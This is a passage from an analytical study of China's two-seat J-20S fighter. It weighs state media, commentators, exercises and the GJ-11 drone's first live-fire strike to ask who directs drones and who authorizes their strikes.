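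In April 2025 the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute found no public evidence that the FH-97A had ever flown. The runway pictures have since superseded that finding. State radio reported in *第十六届中国航展明日开幕* (2026) that the FH-97A had come to the show as a real aircraft for the first time. This explains why CGTN's *Advanced FH-97A UAV to debut at upcoming Airshow China* (2026) announced its "public debut", although a model had been displayed four years earlier. A promotional text on the Chinese portal Sina, *利剑向空 猎空制胜* (2026), adds that the drone has been through many test flights and mock combat exercises, but gives no dates, opponents or results. Photographs from the event show air force insignia on the fuselage. Newdick thinks that if these are authentic, the air force may be evaluating the drone.

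Li Bo of the parent corporation told state radio that the FH-97A can carry air-to-air missiles or bombs in an internal bay, along with radar, cameras or equipment for detecting enemy signals. This fits the developer's description of a wingman as both sensor and ammunition depot. The FH-97A flies at just under the speed of sound, so a J-20S could not cruise at supersonic speed while staying close to it. This makes one of Zhang's objections to the larger canopy a little less serious.

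The promotional text on Sina is also unusually direct about human control, and describes two ways of using the drone. A person can fly it and fight with it by remote control, with a human in the loop (人在回路), or the drone can complete the whole sequence of reconnaissance, control, strike and assessment by itself "after human authorization" (人工授权后).

In the description of the autonomous mode, reconnaissance comes after authorization. If that order is literal, a person gives permission before the drone has found anything and is outside the loop when it attacks a particular target. But this is one clause in an advertisement, and the writer may have listed the four steps only to show that the drone can do them all. In Newdick's English version, a human operator authorizes "the action", which could mean a single attack or the entire mission.

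The advertisement's Chinese text doesn't identify the person who gives the authorization, and it doesn't mention crewed fighters. It describes the FH-97A as a combat aircraft that can fight alone or with several others, and never calls it a loyal wingman. The person could be in the back seat of a J-20S, but could equally be at a ground station. The text also doesn't specify whether that person can withdraw the authorization once the drone has begun its search.

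## State media and designers since the 2025 parade

In the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025, trucks carried several new types of combat drone, and the J-20S flew past with the other stealth fighters near the end, Zhao reported for China Daily. Because the drones were on trucks, the parade could not show whether they work together with the aircraft. It prompted commentators to explain the second seat again, and state television returned to the subject in November 2026. The designers whom newspapers quoted in this period did not discuss the rear-seat officer's job.

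### "Mission commander" and "guiding" drones

The Global Times report on the J-20S's parade debut again quoted Zhang Xuefeng, the military expert who had compared the aircraft to a number 10 in football the year before. He said an extra pilot means "one more mission commander". *F-35 Doesn't Have This*, on the American website 19FortyFive, repeats the remark. Zhang also reused the football comparison, but while his 2024 playmaker set up chances for drones to score, the new one could score alone or "command the members of the warplane formation in combat". The quoted sentence doesn't mention drones, and the members of the formation could be single-seat J-20s.

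A "mission commander" usually runs an operation that a headquarters has ordered, under rules of engagement that someone else wrote, so the title alone doesn't establish who decides whether to shoot. The rules might let the officer approve a strike on a coastal radar, or they might require the officer to check with commanders on the ground first.

Fu Qianshao told the same newspaper that back-seaters were once there for training or to operate weapons, but that the J-20S's second crew member "may not have been for these tasks". Yet on the same day he told China Daily that the rear seat could help train new aviators and let the aircraft make better use of precision-guided weapons. He seems to have been listing possible uses for the seat rather than describing a job he knew about.

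19FortyFive's article also repeats the claim that the new model can "guide drones to carry out strikes against targets". Both 19FortyFive and The Aviationist attribute this to China's defence ministry, but Song Zhongping said it in November 2024, in Zhao's report before that year's airshow.

Fu used similar words on parade day, saying the J-20S was likely to carry out jamming or guide drones onto targets. He then said the person in the back seat is responsible for electronic warfare or for "coordinating strike operations by his or her plane and attack drones". An officer who coordinates strikes by both the fighter and the drones presumably has a say in which of them attacks the radar, which would be target assignment. Fu is a commentator, however, and he described the aircraft's role only as likely.

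China Daily's parade report also cites AVIC's designers as saying that the J-20S can team up with uncrewed aircraft. The list of abilities around that statement matches, almost word for word, what AVIC's spokesman told the newspaper in 2024, so it is better counted as a repeat of his statement than as new evidence from engineers.

"Guide" is weaker than it sounds in English. *从“双20”列阵看人民空军77年奋飞征程*, a PLA Daily article by 张 and 李 (2026), lists "guiding strikes" (引导打击) among the J-20's tasks, along with breaking through defences and keeping track of the battle. It doesn't mention a second seat or drones. An aircraft can guide a strike by finding a target and passing its position to whoever will shoot, and the shooter may still need permission from someone else. Song and Fu may have meant more than this, but their published words are consistent with the weaker meaning.

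### Aita's reading of the parade

Two days after the parade, Aita Moriki, a research fellow at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, described a concept in which artificial intelligence would help the rear-seat officer process complex information and control several drones in real time in combat airspace. In Aita's description, the drones would fly ahead of the crewed aircraft, in the most dangerous airspace, and the officer would control them from far behind.

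The sentence about artificial intelligence has no footnote. Aita introduces it as a summary of a vision that became clearer at the parade, but cites no speech, display text or broadcast that set the vision out. The idea has Chinese precedents. Zhang said in 2024 that artificial intelligence would support a second crew member who commanded other aircraft. The phrases "in real time" and "multiple drones" make the sentence sound like an account of a working system, but it is probably Aita's synthesis of Chinese commentary.

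Other parts of the commentary have firmer sources. Aita cites People's Daily for the general's promise that all the equipment would be in active service. From this, and from the manufacturer's continuous development of the FH-97 line, Aita infers that a new stealth drone on one of the trucks was probably entering mass production. The inference is reasonable if the promise literally covered every item. Aita also predicts that crewed aircraft with several drones will become normal in air battles, citing an earlier Aita study of Chinese strategists' writing, which is second-hand evidence of what those strategists expect.

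According to Aita, Chinese officials stressed at the pre-parade press conference that the J-20S has high-bandwidth links to ground radars and to BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. If true, this would matter because a reliable link to the ground would give a commander there a way to approve or cancel a drone's strike, with the rear-seat officer passing on the decision. But the source Aita cites is a late-August article on the news portal 中华网, and its headline is a question about whether the J-20S will appear in the parade at all. That would be an odd question if officials had just described the aircraft's communications, so the details may well be the portal's own.

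Controlling drones from far behind is also hard to reconcile with Joe's argument that the controller should stay within line of sight to resist jamming. At longer distances, more depends on what the drones do when the link fails. Aita doesn't discuss this, but ends by predicting that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous drones make strike decisions themselves. This is Aita's own expectation about drones in general and isn't based on a Chinese source. If it came true, the officer in the J-20S would have a much smaller job than the one described a few pages earlier.

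### Two designers, and aircraft with one seat

Gong Feng, a deputy chief designer at the Chengdu institute that designed the J-20, spoke at an air force open day in Changchun on 20 September 2025. China Daily called his talk the first detailed introduction to the aircraft by someone inside the project (Zhao and Liu, 2025, *J-20 fighter can easily penetrate air-defense networks, designer says*). He spoke mostly about stealth, range and radar. The newspaper also paraphrases him as saying that the J-20 can form a combat system with early-warning aircraft and uncrewed planes.

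Gong was talking about the J-20 in general, and the aircraft on display was the basic single-seat version. If the published account is accurate, the single-seater can team with drones too. Gong did not say who would command whom, or who would approve a strike.

Gong also said that the J-20's sensors work together to identify targets accurately, and that "smart strike management systems" help give its missiles a higher hit rate than those of earlier jets. So software already takes some part in identifying targets and managing attacks, but he did not explain how much it does before a pilot gets involved, and he did not connect either system to drones.

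Wang Yongqing, chief designer of the single-seat J-35A, had been more forthcoming in May. In *Stealthy guardian of the skies*, an interview by Zhao (2025) for China Daily, he called the aircraft a "coordinator" or "organizer" in air defence against enemy stealth aircraft and cruise missiles that evade ordinary radars. The J-35A can lock onto such a target, share its position with other weapons, such as surface-to-air missiles, and use its own radar to guide them to it.

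A pilot flying alone can apparently coordinate too, so words like "coordinate" don't show that the J-20S needs a second person. Wang's example also separates coordination from strike authorization, because a missile battery on the ground has its own commander, who can decide whether to launch before the J-35A guides a missile.

Wang's account weakens the argument based on the word "coordinator", but not the one based on workload. Sharing a target's position is a short task that the aircraft's computers can mostly handle. But three drones searching a coast for an hour will lose contact, run low on fuel and find transmitters that might belong to an airport, which is a lot for one pilot to follow while flying. Fu gave much the same reason for the rear seat when he said a single pilot would be too busy in real combat.

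The rival explanation, jamming, has a similar problem. A training story printed with the PLA Daily article by 张 and 李 describes a J-20 pilot who jams the opposing side while approaching stealthily, then keeps adjusting the signals from the cockpit until he wins the mock fight. It mentions no second crew member. The story is partly meant to celebrate the unit, but if it is roughly right, one person can do at least some jamming alone.

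### The state television report of 1 November 2026

In a broadcast on 1 November 2026, CCTV said the rear-seat officer was expected to work with drone formations. Li wrote the English account for the Global Times. Two days later, 中华网 posted a longer Chinese account, *歼-20A与歼-20S有何区别* (2026). The Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版) published *新世代ステルス戦闘機「殲20」「殲20A」「殲20S」の違いは何か* (2026). All three accounts retell the same broadcast in different words.

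| Subject | Chinese, 中华网 | Japanese, 人民網日本語版 | English, Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone formations | 指挥, "command" | 指揮, "command" | "manage" |
| Targets | 目标指示, "target indication" | 目標を指示, "indicate targets" | "assign targets" |
| Tasks | 任务分配, "allocation of tasks" | 作戦任務を割り当て, "assign combat tasks" | no separate phrase |
| The operation as a whole | 协调控制, "coordinate and control" | 調整・制御, "coordinate and control" | "coordinate operations" |
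| The officer's title | 指挥官, "commander" | 指揮官, "commander" | "airborne mission coordinator" |

The English version is milder almost everywhere. It replaces "command" with "manage", drops "control" and calls the commander a coordinator. In it, Li also describes the officer as "helping" to assign targets, which neither the Chinese nor the Japanese version does. The Global Times may have wanted a less aggressive tone for foreign readers, or the translator may just have found "manage" more natural. People who read only the English will underestimate how much authority the Chinese version gives the officer.

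"Assign targets" is the only place where the English is stronger than the phrase it seems to translate. 目标指示 means pointing out a target to someone else, as a forward air controller marks one for a bomber. Pointing out a target does not by itself decide who attacks it, but the next phrase is 任务分配, the allocation of tasks. An officer who points out the radar and also allocates the tasks has in effect decided which aircraft attacks it, so Li's shorter phrase is fair.

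Wang Mingliang did not specifically say that the officer assigns targets to drones. In the remark that Li and the Japanese version both attribute to him, the officer indicates targets and assigns tasks to "other aircraft" (其他飞机 in Chinese, 他の航空機 in Japanese), or "multiple platforms" in Li's English. In a report about drone teaming, that probably includes drones. Neither Li nor the Japanese version names a speaker for the sentence about drone formations, so it may come from CCTV's narrator, who probably knew less than Wang about how the air force works.

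CCTV also said the officer is in charge of planning missions against land and sea targets (对地对海任务规划). That might mean choosing the route to the coast and which stretch the drones will search, or changing the plan in flight when the radar moves. A planner can propose an attack that someone else has to approve. Nothing in the three versions covers approving a weapon's release or calling off an attack. Chinese publicity can mention authorization, as the advertisement for the FH-97A drone did, so the omission is a little more noticeable.

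In 2022, according to the South China Morning Post, CCTV's commentator expected the back-seat pilot to order drones to attack. The 2026 report lists more duties for the officer, but ordering an attack is not among them. None of the report's three versions names a type of drone, though the GJ-11 soon became an obvious candidate with new footage that Newdick described on 10 November.

### How "mission-level commands" entered the story

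Within a week, on 8 November, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk gave a more specific account of the rear-seat officer's role. It reported in *中國全球首款雙座隱身戰機殲-20S擬指揮無人僚機改寫空戰* (2026) that the officer supervises several autonomous drones through "mission-level commands" (任務層級指令) instead of continuous manual control. Newtalk credits its account of the crew's duties to the Global Times and People's Daily, but neither Li's Global Times article nor the Japanese People's Daily version contains this statement. Newtalk took its photograph from the X account of Army Recognition, a defence news outlet. The wording might also have come from there, but Newtalk credits the outlet only for the picture.

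The claim is still plausible. With manual control, the officer would steer each drone much as its pilot would, which is hard with one drone and unworkable with three in combat. With a mission-level command, the officer sets the goal and the drones' software handles the flying. Any system that lets one person run several drones probably works somewhat like this. But nobody quoted in the Chinese accounts said that the J-20S does, so the claim shouldn't count as evidence about the aircraft.

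Even if this claim were true, it would not settle who authorizes a strike. An officer giving a mission-level command could tell the drones to search a coast and report any radar, then wait for a decision about each transmitter. The officer could instead tell them to destroy any radar they find, and might then never look at the transmitter that a drone attacks.

Newtalk also attributes these descriptions of the aircraft to the Chinese military, but they came from state media and the commentators they quoted. It sensibly cautions that the results will depend on the data links, the drones' autonomy and how well the air force integrates everything. A day later, the headline of *China dedica el segundo asiento de su caza biplaza J-20S* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper El Español, said that China was dedicating the second seat to a drone operator. CCTV had described a broader job, in which the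 rear-seat officer also runs the fighter's own sensors and communications and plans attacks on land and sea targets.

According to 19FortyFive, Chinese state media and commentators have explicitly given "engagement decisions" to the pilot in the front seat, and electronic warfare, sensors and drone control to the officer behind. In the Chinese version of the CCTV report, which is less explicit, the front-seat pilot concentrates on beating the enemy in air combat and on tactical flying (空战制敌和战术操控). That surely includes deciding when to fire the fighter's own missiles at another aircraft, but it doesn't obviously include approving a drone's attack on a radar.

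If 19FortyFive were right about the drones as well, the rear-seat officer would choose the target and the pilot would give permission to fire. This would give a second person the chance to catch a mistake, but it would also interrupt the pilot in the middle of a fight, which the rear seat is supposed to prevent. Another 19FortyFive article describes a CCTV broadcast in which Zhang explained that the pilot can hand specific missions to other aircraft, while the rear-seat officer shares the workload and coordinates with drones. In Zhang's account the pilot seems to assign the work, whereas Wang gave that task to the rear-seat officer. The commentators may not have considered which of the two has final authority.

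### The light dual-mode fighter

On 4 December 2026, AVIC showed models of a small stealth fighter at the Zhuhai airshow in two versions, one with a cockpit and one without. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) gives its top speed as Mach 1.5 and its load as about 600 kilograms inside the body and 3,400 under the wings and fuselage. The idea is to build both versions on the same production line. Fu thought nobody had done this before with a fighter still in production or development, although the Americans had considered it for the F-35.

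Fan and Liang draw their explanation of how the two versions would fight from Fu and an expert who asked not to be named, and they quote no designer. Fu said that one crewed fighter would typically command several uncrewed copies of itself. The anonymous expert added that pilots would understand the limits of the uncrewed aircraft because their own would be nearly identical.

That would help with target assignment, because a pilot who knows the jet's range and speed is less likely to send one after a radar it can't reach. Nobody could use that knowledge to tell the radar from a civilian airport. The uncrewed version could also keep up with a J-20S better than the subsonic FH-97A can, though neither Fu nor the other expert suggested pairing it with the J-20S.

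Like Wang Yongqing's "coordinator", the concept raises doubt about whether the second seat is needed. Fu and the anonymous expert talk about the pilot and the crewed fighter but don't mention a separate officer for the drones. If one person can command several armed jets while flying another, the J-20S's rear seat is convenient but not necessary. But these are models of a concept, and AVIC may still find that the pilot needs help.

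Coverage of the air force's existing fighters at Zhuhai was lighter. *歼-20A飞行员说：坐进去就不想下来* (王, 李 and colleagues, 2026), a state radio item ahead of the single-seat J-20A's first appearance at the show, quotes one of its pilots. The pilot advises spectators not to blink and doesn't mention drones.

Fu expects the uncrewed version of the new fighter to have a longer range than the crewed one, because fuel can take the place of the cockpit and life-support equipment. The drones could then fly on after their commander had to turn back. Someone would have to decide beforehand whether they may still attack once they are out of contact, and neither Fu nor the anonymous expert said who would make that decision.

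## Exercises that paired crewed fighters with drones

The PLA Air Force was using armed drones and crewed fighters in the same exercises by 2023, more than a year before AVIC acknowledged the J-20S. The fighters were two-seat J-16s, so the second crew member could in principle have directed the drones, but in the exercise that shows the chain of command most clearly, the orders came from the ground.

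### The control tower gives the order

That exercise became public in December 2023, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) has since described it. The Western Theater Command, the PLA's regional command for western China, flew GJ-2s, propeller-driven drones that AVIC sells abroad as the Wing Loong II. The drones sent target data to an air base's control tower, which ordered J-16s to strike.

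The drones sent information to the ground, and the fighters received their order from there. The J-16s may also have received the drones' data directly, but the report did not show their crews telling a drone where to fly or what to attack.

Control towers normally handle take-offs and landings, so someone in the tower may just have been passing on a headquarters' decision to strike. Either way, the J-16 crews were attacking on orders from the ground. They could presumably still hold fire if the target looked wrong, and the tower could call them off by radio until they released a weapon.

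A clip from that August, posted by a pro-PLA YouTube channel, shows the same procedure in more detail. MEMRI's *Footage Of Chinese PLA Drill In Which Drone Is Used To Call* (2023) provides an English transcript. Someone reports a suspected target and asks to identify it from closer up. In reply, "Flying Dragon No. 1", apparently the drone, is told to keep watching while a unit called "Sharp Blade" investigates. A soldier then reports a high-value target and requests support from "Eagle". The commander tells the Eagles, the J-16s, to strike using the drone's information, gives them a position, confirms it and tells them to proceed.

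In the clip, a second unit checks the target before the attack, then one person assigns it to the J-16s and authorizes the strike. After a report of enemy reinforcements, the commander orders the drone to "execute supplementary strike". This order includes no position, and nobody in the transcript checks what the reinforcements are. The clip lasts only a minute, so an editor may have cut those steps. It also doesn't show anyone calling off an attack.

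The clip could show the exercise that became public in December or a different one. If it is the same exercise, the two accounts are only one piece of evidence about how the PLA works.

### The drone regiment and its ground stations

On 10 August 2023, the day after the clip appeared, state television announced joint training between a GJ-2 and two J-16s but gave no date or place for it. According to Global Times' *PLA Air Force holds integration training with fighter jets, armed recon drone* (2023), the public had not seen such an exercise before. This time the drone fired missiles, but the report did not explain what the fighters did.

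Fu Qianshao suggested to the newspaper that the slow drone could take off first and the fighters could catch up with it over the target. Or the fighters could win control of the air, make the first attack and leave the drone to watch the area, because it can stay up much longer. The drone could also arrive first, scout, and "summon the fighter jets when necessary". In that last case the drone's operators would call for the strike, which is nearly the reverse of a fighter crew commanding a drone. Fu said data links would let the aircraft share information and distribute missions in all of these cases, but he didn't say who would assign them.

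The drone's operators were probably far away. In a desert exercise that state television also covered that August, a regiment of the Western Theater Command had to search for, identify and attack several targets in a single GJ-2 flight, with operators far from the airfield. The Global Times reported that one member, Yu Ruichao, said the ground station could connect with the aircraft from anywhere when needed. Janes noted that the television footage showed a mobile station of three vehicles, with a satellite antenna.

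The newspaper identified Li Yang as a member of this regiment, and the report on the J-16 training names a Li Yang as the head of a drone group. If they are the same person, the regiment probably supplied the drone for that exercise too. The regiment had also trained with special forces and army rocket units, so fighters were just one of several users of its target data.

Another member of the regiment said it could transfer drone operators, link planners, staff officers and support personnel to new units. A single rear-seat officer would have to do without most of that team, or reach it by radio. On the ground, different people can study the drone's images, manage the connection and ask headquarters for permission. In a J-20S, one officer might have to do all three while the pilot tries to avoid missiles.

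The ground station also depends on a satellite link, which may work well over a desert in western China. Joe's concern about jamming matters more on missions that break through air defences, the kind that a J-20 unit in eastern China reportedly helped to test.

### A maintainer's claim at Wuhu

The 9th Aviation Brigade flies J-20s from Wuhu in Anhui province. A maintainer affiliated with the brigade claims that it helped validate new combat methods for the J-20, including "MUMT coordinated penetration operations". MUMT stands for manned-unmanned teaming. A June 2026 paper by Eli Tirk centres on this claim, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute summarizes the paper in *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods*. The institute thinks the method is probably meant to suppress or destroy air defences so that other aircraft can attack.

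A maintainer would probably know what the brigade was preparing its aircraft for, but would be less likely to know who approved a drone's attack once the aircraft were in the air. "Supported" could mean that the brigade flew the whole test or that it lent aircraft to a test another unit ran. "Coordinated", like the word AVIC used at the 2024 airshow, doesn't indicate whether the fighter or the drone was in charge.

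Tirk's other evidence is a satellite image taken on 9 October 2024 that shows a J-20 beside two CH-4 drones and ground-control vehicles. The CH-4 is a propeller-driven armed drone from the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the parent company of the FH-97A's maker. The image does not depend on anyone's memory or on state television, and it makes the maintainer's claim more believable. But aircraft parked together have not necessarily flown together, and the image cannot show a radio link or an order.

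The simplest explanation is that people on the ground controlled the drones, since the vehicles are there and the GJ-2 regiment already worked this way. The J-20 pilot could have received the drones' data and attacked a target on orders from a base, much as the J-16 crews did. But the vehicles don't rule out other arrangements, because someone on the ground would probably still handle take-off and landing even if a fighter crew gave the drones their tasks in the air.

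That crew could have included a rear-seat officer, but the date makes it unlikely. AVIC did not show even a model of the J-20S until the following month, and CASI's summary refers to the J-20 without mentioning a two-seater. A single-seat pilot might have directed the drones instead, which Joe thought possible up to a point.

The CH-4s may also have been stand-ins for more advanced drones. They are slow and not stealthy, so they are poorly suited to accompanying a J-20 through air defences. Before risking a newer drone such as the GJ-11, the air force could still have used them to practise radio procedures, test how quickly target data reached the fighter, or find out how much a pilot could handle. The results would apply only partly to newer drones. A pilot who could manage two slow drones circling at a distance might struggle with two fast ones flying ahead into enemy fire. There would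 be less time to check a target, and more reason to let the drones act without the pilot's approval.

A slow drone might still have contributed to the method by circling outside the range of the defences and listening for radar signals, or by flying towards the defences as bait so that the radar switched on and the J-20 could find it. The fighter would then release the weapon, so nobody would need to authorize a strike by the drone.

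The image and the maintainer's claim together make a real test more likely than a photo session, and ground control more likely than control from a J-20S. But the base may have lined up the aircraft for visitors or a camera. A display could include the control vehicles, since they are part of the drone system. The maintainer's claim is harder to reconcile with a display, unless the claim was also publicity. A unit has some reason to exaggerate its role in a fashionable project.

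### From "rudimentary" to "significant progress"

In April 2025 CASI judged that Chinese teaming was rudimentary in practice. A little over a year later, in its summary of Tirk's paper, it described the air force as having "likely made significant progress" in developing effective concepts and tactics. At least part of the change was in what CASI knew, because combat units began helping to validate the methods as early as 2024, according to the same summary, and the satellite image is six months older than the April 2025 judgement. The PLA may have been further along in 2025 than the earlier assessment suggested.

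The two assessments also differ less than they appear to. An air force validates a method to find out whether it works, so a brigade can help with validation while most pilots have never flown with a drone, and the method can still fail. Tirk added a front-line stealth fighter brigade, a particular mission and a date. The summary does not report results or describe a command arrangement that would put the drones under the fighter's crew.

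How mature Chinese teaming looks depends partly on the definition. State television showed the GJ-2 drone training with J-16s more than two years before a November 2025 air force film showed a GJ-11 drone flying with J-20s. The South China Morning Post described the later film as the first time China had publicly shown its teaming technology. The PLA was already teaming in 2023 if the term only requires a crewed aircraft and a drone to take part in one mission. But neither the 2023 exercises nor the evidence from Wuhu shows a fighter's crew giving a drone its tasks, which a stricter definition would require.

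The J-20S has had little time to get past this stage. Its appearance in the September 2025 parade suggests that it was in active service by then, but active service can begin in a test or training unit. The single-seat J-20 went to such units before the Wuhu brigade received it, and the summary of Tirk's paper mentions no J-20S at Wuhu. A combat brigade that receives the two-seater has to train crews before it can find out what a rear-seat officer can manage in a fight.

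### Looking for the J-20S in later exercises

The November 2025 film comes closest to showing a J-20 crew working with a stealth drone. A pilot using the call sign Weilong, a nickname for the J-20, reports, "Weilong 01 received, already collaborating with Xuanlong". Xuanlong is the GJ-11. "Received" suggests that the pilot is answering an instruction, so even in this promotional scene the fighter may not be in command. The pilot doesn't mention an attack or a second crew member.

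A year later, Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) quoted Song Zhongping, who supposed that the GJ-11 had undergone extensive tests before it flew in formation with the J-20. Song did not describe a test in which a fighter crew directed the drone. Zhang Xuefeng thought it worth watching whether the GJ-11 could fly in formation with other fighters at the 2026 airshow. Formation flying requires the drone to keep its position safely, which it can do while taking all its orders from the ground.

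The J-20's regular training looks more traditional. Alongside the article by 张 and 李, PLA Daily printed a story about a mock fight involving more than ten J-20s. The brigade's leader said that there was no script and that the directors introduced surprises at random, but none of the surprises described involved a drone on either side. The main article reviews the J-20's ten years in public, from patrols over the East China Sea to joint exercises near Taiwan, and describes its progress from single-aircraft tactics to fighting alongside other services. It mentions drones only in a light show that drew the outline of a J-20. Secrecy could explain this, and an anniversary article wouldn't cover everything the aircraft has done. Still, the coverage suggests that working with drones was not yet an ordinary part of a J-20 pilot's week, or at least not one the newspaper chose to celebrate.

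章 makes the most direct claim about the J-20S in a December 2026 column for the Chinese edition of the Global Times. 章 writes that the air force has publicly shown both the J-20S and the J-16 operating with drones, and that the rear-seat pilot needs to take on the work of a drone operator. The column does not name an exercise, unit or type of drone for either fighter. 章 makes the familiar point about the pilot's workload, and adds that drones will need to work with crewed fighters because they will have only limited autonomy for a long time.

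That is a fairly good argument for giving the rear-seat officer the job, but the J-16 is a poor example so far. Its rear-seat officer was already available in 2023, yet the tower gave the orders and the drone regiment's own operators worked from the ground.

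## The GJ-11 drone's first live-fire strike

Operators on the ground already control the GJ-11, the drone that sources most often name as the J-20S's partner. On 9 November 2026, state television reported that a GJ-11 had hit its target with the first shot of its first live-fire strike, and named two of the operators. If a rear-seat officer in the J-20S ever directs the drone, that officer will have to share control with people on the ground who can already find a target and launch a weapon at it.

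The GJ-11 is a tailless flying wing with an air intake on top of the fuselage and a flattened exhaust. It carries its weapons inside its belly. CCTV lists air strikes and the suppression of air defences among its missions. Hongdu, an AVIC subsidiary, developed the drone. A less stealthy prototype flew in 2013, and the PLA showed the current design at a parade in 2019. In 2021, Global Times reporters at the Zhuhai airshow saw its two weapons bays open, with several guided bombs in each.

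The GJ-11 is also large, with a take-off weight of over 10 tons, according to Zhang Xuefeng in Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026). Satam (2026), in *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV*, judged it a relatively high-end aircraft that would be expensive for an air force to lose. That is a reason to have a person watch each one closely, but the person needn't be in a J-20S.

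### The November 2025 film

According to CCTV, the GJ-11's entry into service was announced in November 2025, when the air force released a film for its 76th anniversary. TWZ cautioned in *China's Stealthy GJ-11 'Mysterious Dragon' Soars Out Of The Shadows* (2025) that the film alone could not establish that the drone was in service. But satellite images had shown three GJ-11s at Shigatse, an air base in Tibet, from 6 August to 5 September that year, so the drone was at least in late testing.

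The film tells the air force's history through an ordinary family. Towards the end, a GJ-11 takes off and flies in formation with a J-20 and a J-16D, the electronic-warfare version of the J-16. The drone flies in front, which Alcott Wei, in *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone working with crewed J-20*, took as a sign that it is meant to get closer to targets than the crewed aircraft.

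The J-20 in the film had one seat, according to The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025). CGTN's *PLA Air Force unveils GJ-11 stealth drone in 76th anniversary film* (2025) mentions two J-20s, but this is probably a mistake, since other accounts, including a later one in the Global Times, identify the second fighter as a J-16D. The J-16D has a rear seat, but no account of the film connects its occupant with the drone.

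The published descriptions don't show the J-20 controlling the GJ-11 either. The pilot's radio message about working with the drone was a reply to a controller, either on the ground or in a radar plane, who had just said that the drone had arrived at "position 6". A pilot who was already directing the drone would hardly need to be told where it was, so at least in the film's script, the controller knew more about the drone's movements than the pilot did.

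The Aviationist noted that the clip shows only formation flying, and that the drone might have flown autonomously until the pilot "took over" or might have been under ground control. A caption in the same article nevertheless states that the film shows single-seat J-20s can control such drones, and compares it with CCTV's computer-generated images from 2022. The J-20 that flew with a real GJ-11 was a single-seater, and the two-seater has so far led GJ-11s only in animation.

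### "Pressed the launch button"

CCTV covered the strike several times over two days. On 9 November its news service, 央视新闻, published a short report, *攻击-11首次实弹攻击，首发命中！细节揭秘* (2026), in which Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting work closely with colleagues and hit the target on the first attempt. CCTV's military channel introduced them as the first women the air force itself had trained as drone-crew operators. Both were born after 1995 and converted to the GJ-11 in five months.

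None of the reports gives a date or place for the strike. Zhang Xuefeng later said the hit came in training. Beijing Daily cites a March 2026 PLA Daily article reporting that Shi had already dropped live weapons, but it doesn't identify the drone, so this doesn't date the GJ-11's strike. State radio noted that the moment of firing had not been made public.

The crew almost certainly sat on the ground. CCTV's longer feature of 10 November opens with Shi and Fu Ting in a ground control room, searching for targets with two aircraft, presumably both drones, working together. According to the feature, operators control a drone's entire flight by sending it commands from a cabin. The air force can load the cabin onto a transport aircraft and send it to the front, so a crew on the ground can still be close to the fighting.

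Shi is the only person who describes the strike. Cloud hid the target, and for a while she thought the drone would have to land with the weapon still on board. The drone circled once more and the crew found the target. In the short report, she then says that the launch succeeded, but in the longer feature the same quotation reads "successfully pressed the launch button" (成功按下发射按钮). The Chinese sentence has no subject, so Shi, Fu Ting or a colleague could have pressed it, though the natural reading is that Shi did.

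CCTV did not say what Fu Ting did. The feature describes flying the aircraft, running its payload (sensors and weapons) and monitoring the data link as separate fields that have to work together, but does not match any of them to a person. CCTV also did not say how many colleagues took part, or whether any of them outranked the two operators.

It also did not say who gave the order to fire. Pressing the button carries out a release that somebody has authorized, and that permission may have come from the senior person in the cabin, an officer running the exercise or a briefing before take-off. On a training flight, somebody had presumably chosen the target in advance. The crew therefore had to find it through the cloud, but probably did not have to decide whether striking it was lawful.

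Shi's worry about landing with the weapon implies that the drone would have kept it if the crew could not find the target. People found the target and a person triggered the launch, so a human was in the loop for this shot. The account doesn't show that the GJ-11 always works this way, and an air force would be especially careful with a new drone's first live weapon.

No account of the strike mentions a fighter. CCTV's feature promotes cooperation between crewed aircraft and drones, so CCTV had good reason to mention a J-20 if one had found the target or passed on the order. Secrecy could explain the omission, but the simpler explanation is that no fighter took part. 中华网's commentary *攻击-11高清照与实弹细节公开 展示现役无人机自信* (2026) cites the hit as proof of mature coordination between the drone, its sensors, the data link, weapons control and the "ground control seats" (地面操控席位). One hit is weak evidence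 of maturity, but even this favorable account does not list a crewed aircraft among the parts of the system.

The commentary also argues that five months of conversion training shows how automated and easy to operate the GJ-11 is. If so, a rear-seat officer could learn to direct one fairly easily. But Shi had done more than a hundred hours on a simulator before she operated a real drone, and the feature says operators need to master more than a dozen specialist subjects. A rear-seat officer would have to learn some of this in addition to the J-20S's own radar, jamming equipment and weapons.

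### What Zhang Xuefeng and Fu Qianshao said

The day after the strike became public, Zhang said in 央视新闻's *飞得远、打得准、突防强，攻击‑11能承担哪些特殊作战任务？* (2026) that a crewed stealth fighter would open an air corridor, clear away obstacles and "command" (指挥) the GJ-11 to strike high-value targets. This is a stronger claim than his 2024 remark that the J-20S "may" gain the ability to command loyal wingmen. However, he did not name the type of fighter or mention a second crew member, and he was describing what the drone can do in principle, not the strike that Shi's crew had carried out.

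Zhang also said that the GJ-11 has an infrared sensor under its nose, which can find targets on land or at sea and guide the drone's weapons to them. He thought the drone was well suited to hunting mobile missile launchers inside defended airspace. A fighter crew could therefore order an attack on a launcher without seeing it. Someone in the ground cabin, or the drone's software, would have to confirm that the object in the image was the intended target.

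Fu Qianshao said on state radio that the GJ-11 suits this work better than older drones because it can keep up with a fighter. Most armed drones have piston or turboprop engines and are too slow, whereas the GJ-11 has a turbofan, the kind of jet engine that fighters use. It could scout ahead of the fighter and carry extra weapons for it.

Fu Qianshao said drones of this kind could intercept distant aircraft "according to instructions sent by the pilot" of the crewed fighter, and that this might become an important form of air combat. On ground attack, he said only that one could "have them" carry it out when necessary, without saying who would give the order. CCTV describes the GJ-11's weapons as being for surface targets, so the only orders he specifically attributed to the pilot are for a mission the drone is not publicly known to perform. He too spoke of the pilot, not a rear-seat officer.

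CCTV's narration includes a weaker version of the same idea, in which drones launch guided weapons "under the guidance of" crewed aircraft (在有人机的引导下). Song Zhongping told the Global Times that crewed aircraft might control drones in future air combat, or that drones with highly advanced artificial intelligence might accompany fighters as genuine wingmen, but that such wingmen were "not yet a reality". If he is right, people will have to keep directing the GJ-11 for some time, and the cabin crew is already trained to do it.

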